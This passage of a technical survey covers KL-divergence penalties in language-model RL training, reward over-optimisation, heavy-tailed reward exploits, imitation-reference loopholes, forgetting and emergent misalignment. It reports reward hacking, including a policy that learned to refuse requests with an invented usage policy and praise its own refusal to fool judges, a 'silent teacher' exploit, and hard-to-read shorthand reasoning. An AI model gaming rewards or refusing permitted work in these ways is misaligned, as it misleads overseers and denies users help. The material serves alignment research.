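Up to a constant, this equals β times the KL divergence to a single reference proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$. For example, suppose the first model gives two actions probabilities of 0.5 each, the current policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and $\alpha=0.5$. The combined reference then gives them 0.75 and 0.25. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the usual fixed reference, and setting $\alpha=0$ is equivalent to resetting the reference to the current policy at every iteration.

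They trained models to be helpful in dialogue and had Qwen2-72B-Instruct judge 1,000 test responses.

| Training | Mean reward | Wins against the first model | Wins against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.07 | 80.9% | – |
| Both penalties, no clipping | 9.52 | 88.4% | 58.5% |
| Both penalties and clipping | 9.58 | 90.4% | 60.4% |

He and colleagues also plotted reward against KL divergence. Both new variants earned more reward at the same divergence, and their lead grew as the divergence increased. This result is more informative than the win rates, which alone could reflect a weaker pull towards the first model.

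Their explanation is that the moving reference opens up responses that the first model hardly supports. The algebra only partly supports this. When training settles, $\pi_t$ and the optimum coincide, and solving for the policy gives $\pi_0\exp(r/\alpha\beta)$ up to normalisation, which is the ordinary optimum with a coefficient of $\alpha\beta$. The double penalty therefore has the same set of possible end points as the single one, and a response with zero probability under $\pi_0$ stays at zero for any $\alpha$ above 0. The improvement must come from how training approaches the optimum, with PPO stopping further short of its own. This is good for developers because, unlike plain resets, the method permanently ties the policy to the first model for any positive $\alpha$.

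### Published settings

The next table lists penalty coefficients from open reports and code released in 2025 and 2026. It includes *Through the Valley* (2025), a study of small reasoning models. A dash means the published settings don't mention resets.

| Source | Coefficient | Reference | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero and first stage of R1) | 0.001 | latest replaced policy | every 400 steps |
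| *Scaling Up RL* | 0.0001 | distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model at first | by hand, after a decline or plateau |
| *Through the Valley* | 0.0001 | supervised model | – |
| *ReviewGuard* | 0.1 | model from the previous stage | never |
| Open Instruct library, as given by Lambert | 0.05 | user's choice | – |

The coefficients span a factor of 1,000, but the strength of the constraint may vary less, because the rewards differ in scale and the runs differ in length. A run of 10,000 steps has far more time to drift from the reference than a run of three passes over a small dataset. Huang and colleagues write that ProRL, a 2025 recipe for prolonged training, also resets the reference policy, as DeepSeek does.

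The table omits several large open models of 2026, including GLM-5 and the Kimi series from K2 to K3, because their developers dropped the penalty, according to Lambert. Whether they dropped it entirely depends on what counts as a reference. Huang and colleagues classify the method behind the 2025 Kimi models as one that implicitly resets its reference, because it fits the log ratio between successive policies to the reward.

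As far as is publicly known, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not released comparable settings for their current commercial models. Outsiders cannot tell whether those models were trained with a reference penalty or, if so, which model served as the reference, how large β was and how often the reference changed. The impression that the penalty is going out of use therefore comes from open recipes and may not hold for the most widely used systems.

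## Testing whether the penalty keeps a flawed reward from being exploited

To tell whether a penalty protected the true reward, an evaluator needs a second score that training never optimises, such as human ratings or a stronger judge's verdicts. Published coefficients do not show this. The evaluator saves checkpoints during the run, scores each one both ways, and plots the proxy reward and the second score against the KL divergence from the reference. Both curves usually rise at first. Over-optimisation begins where the second score starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising.

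### The 2022 curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran a version of this test in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and several later studies copied it. Human ratings at every checkpoint would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of the labels to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy with PPO and, separately, with best-of-n sampling.

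Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses from the unchanged reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It involves no training, but the kept responses follow a different distribution from the reference, and its divergence has a simple formula. Let $F$ be the share of the reference's responses that score below a given response. For a random response, $F$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $nF^{n-1}$, which is also the probability ratio between the two policies. Since $\log F$ averages $-1/n$ over the kept responses, averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives

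$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With $n=16$, the formula gives $2.7726-0.9375$, or 1.84 nats. A thousand samples give 5.9 nats, and 60,000 give 10. The formula is exact if no two responses tie and an upper bound otherwise.

Gao and colleagues wrote the gold reward as a function of $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, starting from zero at the reference:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

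The fitted constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods, and $b$ determines how quickly exploitation reduces the gains. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Setting the derivatives to zero gives peaks at $d=a/2b$ for best-of-n and $d=e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. For example, if $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the gold reward under reinforcement learning peaks at a divergence of 20 nats and returns to its starting value at 148 nats.

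Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so they withstood more optimisation. More data helped too, although proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL budget tuned on one method is of little use for the other.

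### Does the penalty improve the trade-off?

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in all of those runs except one comparison, in which they varied its coefficient. Policies that had moved equally far had the same gold reward, whatever the coefficient. The penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, as stopping the run early would.

At the same KL, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward, as expected, since the policy that maximises the penalised objective has the highest proxy reward possible for its KL. Their gold reward was no higher, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits each update, and they could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty.

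Other accounts are more favourable to the penalty. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, though training may take more steps to reach that distance. This directly contradicts Gao's 2022 result. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that with an ordinary reward model, a policy trained with KL regularisation did much better than one trained without it. This is easier to reconcile with Gao's finding because it compares final policies rather than policies at equal KL. A penalty can keep a run from going too far, but so can stopping the run at the right moment.

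The same paper then fine-tuned the reward model to be pessimistic, so that it no longer overrates unfamiliar responses. A policy trained on this reward without regularisation ended far from the reference and still performed well. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reported a similar result with a method that tracks which responses the reward model's training data cover. This method avoided over-optimisation at large KL distances, while KL penalties with several coefficients failed to prevent it at smaller ones. The region within a KL limit of the reference evidently differs from the region where the reward model is accurate.

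*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general objection that maximising a wrong reward within a smaller region is still maximising a wrong reward. It proposes correcting the reward. This seems right, but a developer who doesn't know where the reward is wrong may only be able to restrict the region.

### How much data supports how much KL

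The shape of the curves has held up reasonably well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the results are not evidence for the logarithm in particular.

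Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy may move when its reward model has learned from $M$ comparisons. Assume that true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. Then no policy within a budget of $K$ nats can gain more than

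$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit is the square-root curve of 2022, which allows a gain of 1.92 standard deviations for best-of-16, slightly above the true average of 1.77 for the best of 16 normal draws. The second limit exists because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ matter for a given prompt, and the data contain no evidence for preferring any response outside them. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase.

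They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they took the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance and a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment could not distinguish them, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fitted slightly better. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted clearly better. The study reweighted or selected samples from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so it leaves out anything that training might find but the reference almost never produces.

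### Tests with newer judges

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on creative writing using online DPO. The proxies were Qwen3 language models that compared two stories, some reasoning before giving a verdict and others answering immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold evaluator on a fixed set of stories, but training with the judges that answered immediately produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings.

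In one run, the policy's gold rating followed the familiar rise and fall, climbing to 803 under a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters and then dropping to 501 by step 460. Under an off-the-shelf version of that judge, not trained on story preferences, the policy's rating was 542 at the same step. A developer who chose a judge by its accuracy on stored pairs would have had no warning of this. However, the gold evaluator was itself a model that answers without reasoning first, and it may miss the same flaws as the judges that produced the better results. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive.

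Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. They trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. With judges that did not reason, the proxy reward rose and the gold score eventually fell, much as in 2022. These runs had no KL penalty, because Liu and colleagues had not seen one improve performance. (A penalty in GRPO's loss may constrain the policy less than its coefficient suggests, as the section on estimation explained, so this is only weak evidence against an exact reverse-KL penalty.)

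With reasoning judges the gold score kept rising, but the responses show that these runs did not succeed. A policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and add an assessment praising its own refusal. The gold judge rated this highly, as did GPT-4.1, the default judge for the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where the policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

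This is a serious problem for the whole method because a gold judge is only another proxy. If the same trick earns high scores from both the training judge and the gold judge, their score curves never diverge. The reasoning judges were trained on the gold judge's reasoning, which may have made shared weaknesses more likely, but GPT-4.1 was not used in their training.

Tasks with an exact answer avoid the difficulty because the true reward of every sampled response is known. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) turns executable rules into a reward that checks both the decision and the grounds for it, then corrupts one stage of the checking at a time. It compares each run with a control run on the exact reward. One verifier that rewarded too generously lowered the true reward in every replication, significantly in most, and the policy exploited a second generous verifier even more.

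### How much exploitation a budget allows

Even if the penalty keeps the average KL below some limit, the policy can still exploit the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a penalty limits how much the policy changes, but not in which direction. The probability of an exploit stays small only if both the reference's probability of that exploit and the KL limit are small.

The table gives the highest exploit rate that each KL budget permits. These rates are calculated by classifying each response as an exploit or not. The KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference over those two classes cannot exceed their KL divergence over full responses.

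| Exploit rate under the reference | Budget of 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| One in a hundred | 8.1% | 36% | 100% |

Ziegler's sentiment runs targeted a divergence of ten nats from the reference, and many later runs move further. At that distance, the penalty alone guarantees very little. A much tighter budget keeps exploits rare, but two things can still go wrong, as discussed next. Rare exploits may still matter if each earns an enormous reward, and the reference may give bad behaviour more probability than people assume.

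### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider rewards with a heavy tail, where the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than exponentially as the value grows. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) Suppose a response from the reference policy earns more than $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, for any $t$ above 1. The average reward is 2. One response in a million earns more than 1,000, and those responses average 2,000.

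Now build a policy that copies the reference 99% of the time and otherwise samples from that top millionth. Its average reward is $0.99\times2+0.01\times2{,}000$, or about 22, a gain of 20. Sampling only from the top millionth would cost $\ln 10^6=13.8$ nats. The KL of a mixture is never more than the weighted average of its parts, so doing this 1% of the time costs at most 0.14 nats. (The exact figure is 0.08.)

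The bargain improves further out in the tail.

| Responses mixed in earn more than | Their share under the reference | How often the policy uses them | KL at most (nats) | Gain in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | one in a million | 1% | 0.14 | 20 |
| 10,000 | one in 100 million | 0.1% | 0.018 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | one in a trillion | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 20 |

If the policy uses the extreme responses slightly more often than this, the gain in measured reward grows without limit while the penalty still shrinks to zero. If the extreme scores are errors of the reward model, the true reward hardly changes, because the policy is almost identical to the reference. "Catastrophic" therefore means that optimisation brings almost no improvement in true reward, not necessarily that it does damage.

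The theorem requires a finite average reward and a tail that falls more slowly than every exponential, meaning that $e^{ct}\Pr(\text{reward}>t)$ goes to infinity for every positive $c$. Then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. The extension to language models requires a reward that depends only on the finished text and deterministic transitions, which appending a token satisfies. This version of the proof does not cover tools with random output. A KL penalty that compares how often the two policies visit each state, instead of which actions they choose, has the same weakness.

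Exploiting the reward gains much less when its tail is light. If the chance of a reward above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, the top millionth averages only 14.8, and mixing it in 1% of the time adds 0.14 instead of 20. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy's true reward grows without bound as β falls, provided that the proxy is the sum of the true reward and an independent error, both are light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. This happens because the weight in the exponential formula, $\exp((\text{true}+\text{error})/\beta)$, splits into two factors, and the factor for the true reward is the same as it would be without the error.

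Independence is a strong assumption, and it isn't enough for the error to average zero at every quality level. In one example, the true reward is normally distributed, but only responses of middling quality have any error. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with large positive errors, so selecting for high scores yields an average true reward of zero.

#### What real reward models look like

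Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one they found had a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that used it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03. This is the opposite of the pattern in the table, where a small divergence brings a large gain in reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and both models are old and small by the standards of 2026, so it does not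 establish how current reward models behave.

These measurements do not explain the 2022 curves. If errors in real reward models are light-tailed and independent of quality, over-optimisation should not happen, but it does. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are linked, so that whatever makes a reward model overrate a text also tends to make the text bad.

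#### Replies

Bounding the reward removes the extreme form of the problem. In the example, clipping rewards at 10 cuts the gain from 20 to 0.08. More generally, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, as they do for checkers that return 0 or 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in average reward to $\sqrt{K/2}$, which is 0.2 at 0.08 nats. But this limit reaches 1 at two nats and provides no constraint beyond that, so ordinary exploitation of a bounded reward is still possible at the divergences real runs reach.

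The bound has to apply to each response. Kwa and colleagues note that squashing only the average reward makes matters worse, because once the average is high, the policy gains most by reducing the KL. Clipping can also create a new error where large values are real, as when a trading agent with clipped profits has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead replaces KL with a Rényi divergence of order above 1. At order 2, this is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient behind chi-squared preference optimisation. The policy in the first row of the table has a Rényi divergence of 4.6 nats but a KL of only 0.08, so a tight limit on the Rényi divergence would rule it out. The paper proves that such a limit prevents unbounded reward inflation when tails are sub-Weibull, a class that includes some heavy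 tails but not tails as heavy as $1/t^2$.

### When the reference is itself an imitation

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, question the reference policy instead of the reward. Ideally, the trained policy would stay close to how the people who wrote the pretraining data would act, but the penalty measures its distance from a pretrained model that imitates them.

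Suppose that human teachers never answer a student with silence, but a model trained to imitate them has learned to do so once in 10,000 replies. The model is an excellent imitator, since the KL divergence from the humans to the model is only 0.0001 nats. A policy that always answers with silence has a divergence of 9.2 nats from the model, which is within many KL budgets, but its divergence from the humans is infinite. Pretraining makes the divergence from the humans to the model small, and the penalty limits the policy's divergence from the model. Neither controls the policy's divergence from the humans, because KL divergences do not obey the triangle inequality.

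Their theorem explains why a careful imitator would leave such openings. It concerns an idealised Bayesian learner that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis that fits the data, there is a second that agrees with it until some event first occurs, and maximises the reward from then on. Both fit the data equally well because the event has never happened. If the second program is $\Delta$ bits longer, the learner gives it at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the weight of the first.

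A policy can therefore wait for the event and then switch to maximising reward. This adds about $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\Delta$ nats, to its divergence from the reference policy, however long the episode. The increase is small if both the event and the reward function are simple to describe. More training data helps only by making unprecedented events more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

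#### The silent teacher

The researchers looked for the same effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. Mixtral played the student in a conversation and also served as the reference policy. A policy trained with PPO played the teacher, and its reward was the sentiment of the student's replies, scored from 0 to 1. Fixed penalty coefficients had either stopped the teacher from learning or failed to restrain it, so the researchers built a network that cannot exceed a set KL budget for the whole 256-token episode.

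With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty message tends to get an empty reply, which the sentiment model rates as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to more of them, so continuing added almost nothing to the divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more empty exchanges into the episode. With 10 nats, it did not have enough budget to change the spacing and could not ensure empty replies, but it still used almost all of its budget to move towards silence, with moderate success.

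In comparisons of the transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo rated the untrained model's teaching above that of the 10-nat policies in 85% of pairs and above that of the 20-nat policies in 89%. Lengthening the conversations did not make the silence rarer, and at 20 nats it made the silence more frequent, even though the budget per token was smaller. The 20-nat budget averages 0.08 nats per token, which would look harmless in a training log.

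The experiment supports part of the argument by showing that a modest divergence budget allows a lasting switch to simple behaviour that the demonstrators would rarely or never have shown. Cohen and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations would look like this, which would put the policy more than 10 nats from the people behind the data, but they have not measured that distance directly. They also concede that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment does not confirm the theorem's claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple.

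#### Replies

A fair criticism of the experiment is that its reward was poor. Scoring an empty reply as 0 would have closed this loophole, and a reward model trained on examples of silent teachers might have given them lower scores. The criticism does not apply to the theorem, which covers any reward function with a short description. However, the theorem assumes a learner that nobody can build.

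Stopping earlier or tightening the budget helps. The 10-nat policies were better than the 20-nat ones, but still much worse than no training. A budget tight enough to prevent the switch might also prevent useful learning, since a good new behavior uses as much of the budget as a bad one that is equally rare under the reference policy.

Cohen and colleagues propose a reference that, at each step, gives an action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis about the demonstrator that is still plausible. If the true demonstrator is among those hypotheses, the reference never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so a policy within $K$ nats of the reference is also within $K$ nats of the demonstrator. The reference's probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. No one knows how to compute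 this reference for a language model. An ensemble might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where a failure could be disastrous.

### What to log, and what failure looks like

The average KL leaves out most of what matters in both arguments. An evaluator should log the total KL of each response, summed over its tokens, along with the upper percentiles across responses, and should measure KL from the initial model as well as from the current reference. A plot of KL by token position shows whether the policy diverges mostly in the early tokens and little afterward, as the silent teacher did.

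The proxy reward needs a separate column from the penalty, showing both the mean and the median. In the heavy-tail example, the mean rises from 2 to 22 while the median rises only from 1.41 to 1.42.

Lambert describes getting an independent score by splitting the preference data in half, training one reward model on each half, and using the second only for evaluation. This catches errors caused by the particular sample of comparisons, but it will miss errors that both halves share, such as a bias toward long answers, so the evaluation should also include a judge from another model family and some human reading. If judges' ratings are on separate scales, like the proxy and gold ratings that Raychev and colleagues plot, they can show a change of direction, but the numerical gap between them is meaningless.

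A rising gradient norm may be an early warning that the policy is exploiting the reward. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics with a language model as judge, the gradient norm rose just as the true reward collapsed. Penalising the gradient norm instead of the KL prevented the collapse. They do not claim that every exploit raises the gradient norm, and a policy could settle into a broad, flat region where the judge is wrong.

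| Pattern in the log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Proxy reward rises, independent score falls | over-optimisation; the best checkpoint is an earlier one |
| Both scores rise, readers find the text worse | an exploit that fools both judges |
| Mean proxy reward rises, median stays flat | a few responses with extreme scores |
| High KL in the first tokens, then almost none | a switch to a simple or repetitive pattern |
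| Gradient norm jumps as the proxy reward climbs | a sharp peak in the proxy, possibly an error |
| KL suddenly becomes very large | a bug or a broken model |

Human readers should see the highest-scoring responses and those with the largest KL, as well as a random sample. A random sample of 200 responses has a 13% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of responses. If a behaviour occurs in only one response in 1,000, an evaluator needs to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

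## Testing what fine-tuning preserves, with the penalty and without it

A reference penalty helps keep a model from exploiting its reward, and it may also preserve abilities and habits that the reward doesn't measure, such as a coding model's refusal to help with a crime. Exploitation is less of a concern when the reward comes from a reliable checker, and many developers of RLVR recipes since 2025 have set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero. To find out what a model loses without the penalty, an evaluator has to test it before and after training, using tasks that were not part of the training.

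### Why many recipes drop the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), which introduced the algorithm of that name, argues that the penalty is unnecessary when a model learns long chains of reasoning. RLHF is meant to change a model's behaviour without moving it far from the initial model, but a model learning to reason at length can move very far from its starting point. Instead of a learned reward, DAPO uses a rule that assigns 1 to a correct answer and −1 to any other. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training on very long outputs, also removes the penalty, following DAPO.

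The argument shows that a strong penalty toward the initial model would hinder training, but the policy could still lose something valuable as it moves away from that model. A developer could also keep the penalty but use a small β or reset the reference, as DeepSeek and NVIDIA did.

Another reason to drop the penalty is that the reference model uses compute and memory. A frozen copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. Dropping the penalty doesn't always save these resources. The runs in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) switch off the penalty in both the reward and the loss but still use the reference model to compute log probabilities.

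*APO* (2025) compares training with and without the penalty for a model that handles both images and text. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and scored higher on reasoning tasks at most checkpoints. However, its scores were less stable and seem to have fallen late in training, while the penalised model's kept rising. (The paper's description of this result says "with KL penalty" for both models, evidently by mistake.) The penalised model was consistently better on general benchmarks. Reasoning scores from early in training would therefore not have shown the penalty's benefits.

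### What unpenalised training forgets

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning runs rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT answers came from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o.

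The researchers then tested the language models on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task, including tests of common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between accuracy on the new task and benchmark scores. With reinforcement learning, benchmark scores barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose. SFT also improved accuracy but eroded old abilities, most steeply in mathematics.

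The forward KL from the original model to the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted much of the forgetting. This is convenient because it can be measured on the training prompts without a list of all the language model's old tasks, which nobody can make.

To test the relationship more thoroughly, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that labels images of handwritten digits and of clothing. They fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any label of the right parity, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A quadratic curve in forward KL explained 96% of the variance in forgetting. Reverse KL, which the usual penalty uses, explained 93%, and total variation explained 80%. Changes in the network's weights or internal activations explained between 34% and 58%.

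They also controlled the KL directly. For each digit, they worked out the correct labels closest to the original network's output and used those for SFT. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. So at least in this small case, forgetting depends on how far the output distribution moves, not on which algorithm moves it. For the language models, the curve explained 71% of the variance, so typical errors were about half as large as the overall spread.

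#### Why on-policy training stays close

Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples and pushes down the probability of wrong answers. SFT does neither, so either difference could explain the result. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry task. A method that trained only on the model's own correct samples behaved like GRPO, while one that used wrong answers from an external model behaved like SFT, so the benefit comes from on-policy data.

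They support this with a theorem for rewards of 0 and 1. Among all policies that always succeed, the closest to the original in reverse KL is the original restricted to its correct answers. Its divergence from the original is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the original success rate. This is 1.4 nats for a problem the original model solves 25% of the time and 4.6 nats for one it solves 1% of the time. According to the theorem, policy gradient training converges to this policy even without a penalty.

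The proof requires each update to fit a reweighted distribution almost exactly, whereas real training takes many small steps. In the earlier example, the wrong answer has probability 0.5 and the two correct answers have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. The closest successful policy keeps the odds between the correct answers at 1.5 to 1 and lies 0.69 nats from the original. Exact gradient steps raise those odds to 12.8 to 1 and move the policy 0.97 nats away by the time the wrong answer's probability falls to 0.1%. SFT on answers from a teacher who always writes the rarer correct answer would move the policy 1.61 nats away, and a teacher whose wording the model would almost never use could move it hundreds of nats. On-policy training therefore stays fairly close to the original, but not as close as the theorem suggests.

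#### A direct test of β

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a similar comparison with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the number puzzle Countdown, then tested it on the other two tasks, as well as on mathematics and two safety benchmarks. The SFT answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. GRPO used β = 0.05 here. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the others, in percentage points.

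| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Repeating the GRPO runs without the penalty (β = 0) left the balance between gains and drops about the same, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. The table shows that GRPO also caused the most forgetting in those models even with the penalty. The penalty may therefore help mainly where training would otherwise do damage, although a single exception is weak evidence for this.

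Training doesn't have to be fully on-policy to reduce forgetting. SFT on correct answers that the model generated at the start of each epoch caused little or no forgetting, while SFT on answers from only the initial model caused a lot.

Chen and colleagues also found that KL predicted forgetting less well than in *RL's Razor*. The correlation across models, methods and tasks was 0.52, so a linear fit on KL would explain only 27% of the variance. After GRPO training on Countdown, Qwen 1.5B had a KL of 34.9 from its initial version and had lost 0.9 points on other tasks. After training on its own initial answers to MMLU, its KL was only 3.0, but it had lost 14.0 points. The same divergence may do more harm on one task than on another, so a developer cannot assume that a KL limit that is safe for one task is safe for the next.

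### Whether this holds for long training

*RL's Razor* trained its language models with reinforcement learning for only one pass over the data, and *Retaining by Doing* trained its models for two. The evidence that unpenalised training forgets little therefore comes from short runs, whereas DAPO argues for dropping the penalty in long reasoning runs, where the policy moves far from its starting point.

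A simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests that the distance to the target affects how much old knowledge reinforcement learning preserves. They modelled the policy as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, and moved the second towards a target. As Lambert explains, SFT corresponds to minimising the forward KL from target to policy, and reinforcement learning to minimising the reverse KL. Both divergences are between the policy and the target, not the reference. Minimising the reverse KL left the old-knowledge curve almost untouched when the target was nearby, but damaged it when the target was distant.

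Real runs also include counterexamples. In one, Li and colleagues trained a Llama model on database queries without a penalty, and it lost about eight points in mathematics. That score was Pass@k, which also reflects the loss of rarer solutions.

According to *FIPO* (2026), an earlier analysis by the same team found that reinforcement learning left the output distribution identical at more than 98% of generation steps. Changes at the other 2% can still add up. In a 4,096-token response, 2% is 82 tokens, and if the policies differ by 1 nat at each of them, the whole response is 82 nats from the reference. A sparse change can also be important if it affects, for example, the token that determines whether the model refuses a request or complies.

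### Readable reasoning

A reference penalty favors readable reasoning even if the checker scores only the final answer, because ordinary prose is likely under the reference and private shorthand is not. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of shorthand that each diverge from the reference by 3 nats, a penalty summed over the tokens with β = 0.001 lowers the reward by 3 points, which is more than a correct answer adds.

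The protection weakens if the shorthand becomes predictable. After a few lines of shorthand, the reference policy may predict more of it, just as Mixtral came to predict silence from the silent teacher. If the divergence falls to 0.1 nats per token, the penalty for the same passage is 0.1 points.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with a small penalty, but the model's reasoning still mixed languages and was hard to read, which suggests that a weak penalty is not enough to prevent these problems. For DeepSeek-R1, the company added supervised examples of readable reasoning and a separate reward for keeping to one language. This does not show how much worse the text would have been with no penalty. The forgetting studies above did not measure the readability of the models' reasoning, so the effect of β on it remains largely untested.

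### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on code with hidden security flaws, and the models began to give harmful answers to unrelated everyday questions. The paper called this emergent misalignment. It is a problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because training on a narrow dataset can change a model's behaviour on unrelated topics.

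Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents this kind of misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice, and added λ times the KL divergence to the supervised loss. The divergence compares the trained and original models' next-token distributions on the fine-tuning examples. It is not computed on the general questions where misalignment appears, so the penalty can affect the answers to those questions only indirectly, through the shared weights. The penalty needed hardly any extra memory, because they trained a small add-on to the weights and could recover the original model by switching the add-on off.

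GPT-4o-mini judged the answers to 24 open-ended general questions and to held-out questions from the training domain. Harmful answers to the training-domain questions count as successful learning, since a customer's fine-tuning is supposed to work. The table averages the results over the four datasets.

| λ | Harmful answers, general questions | Harmful answers, training domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 35.7% |
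| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 2.3% |

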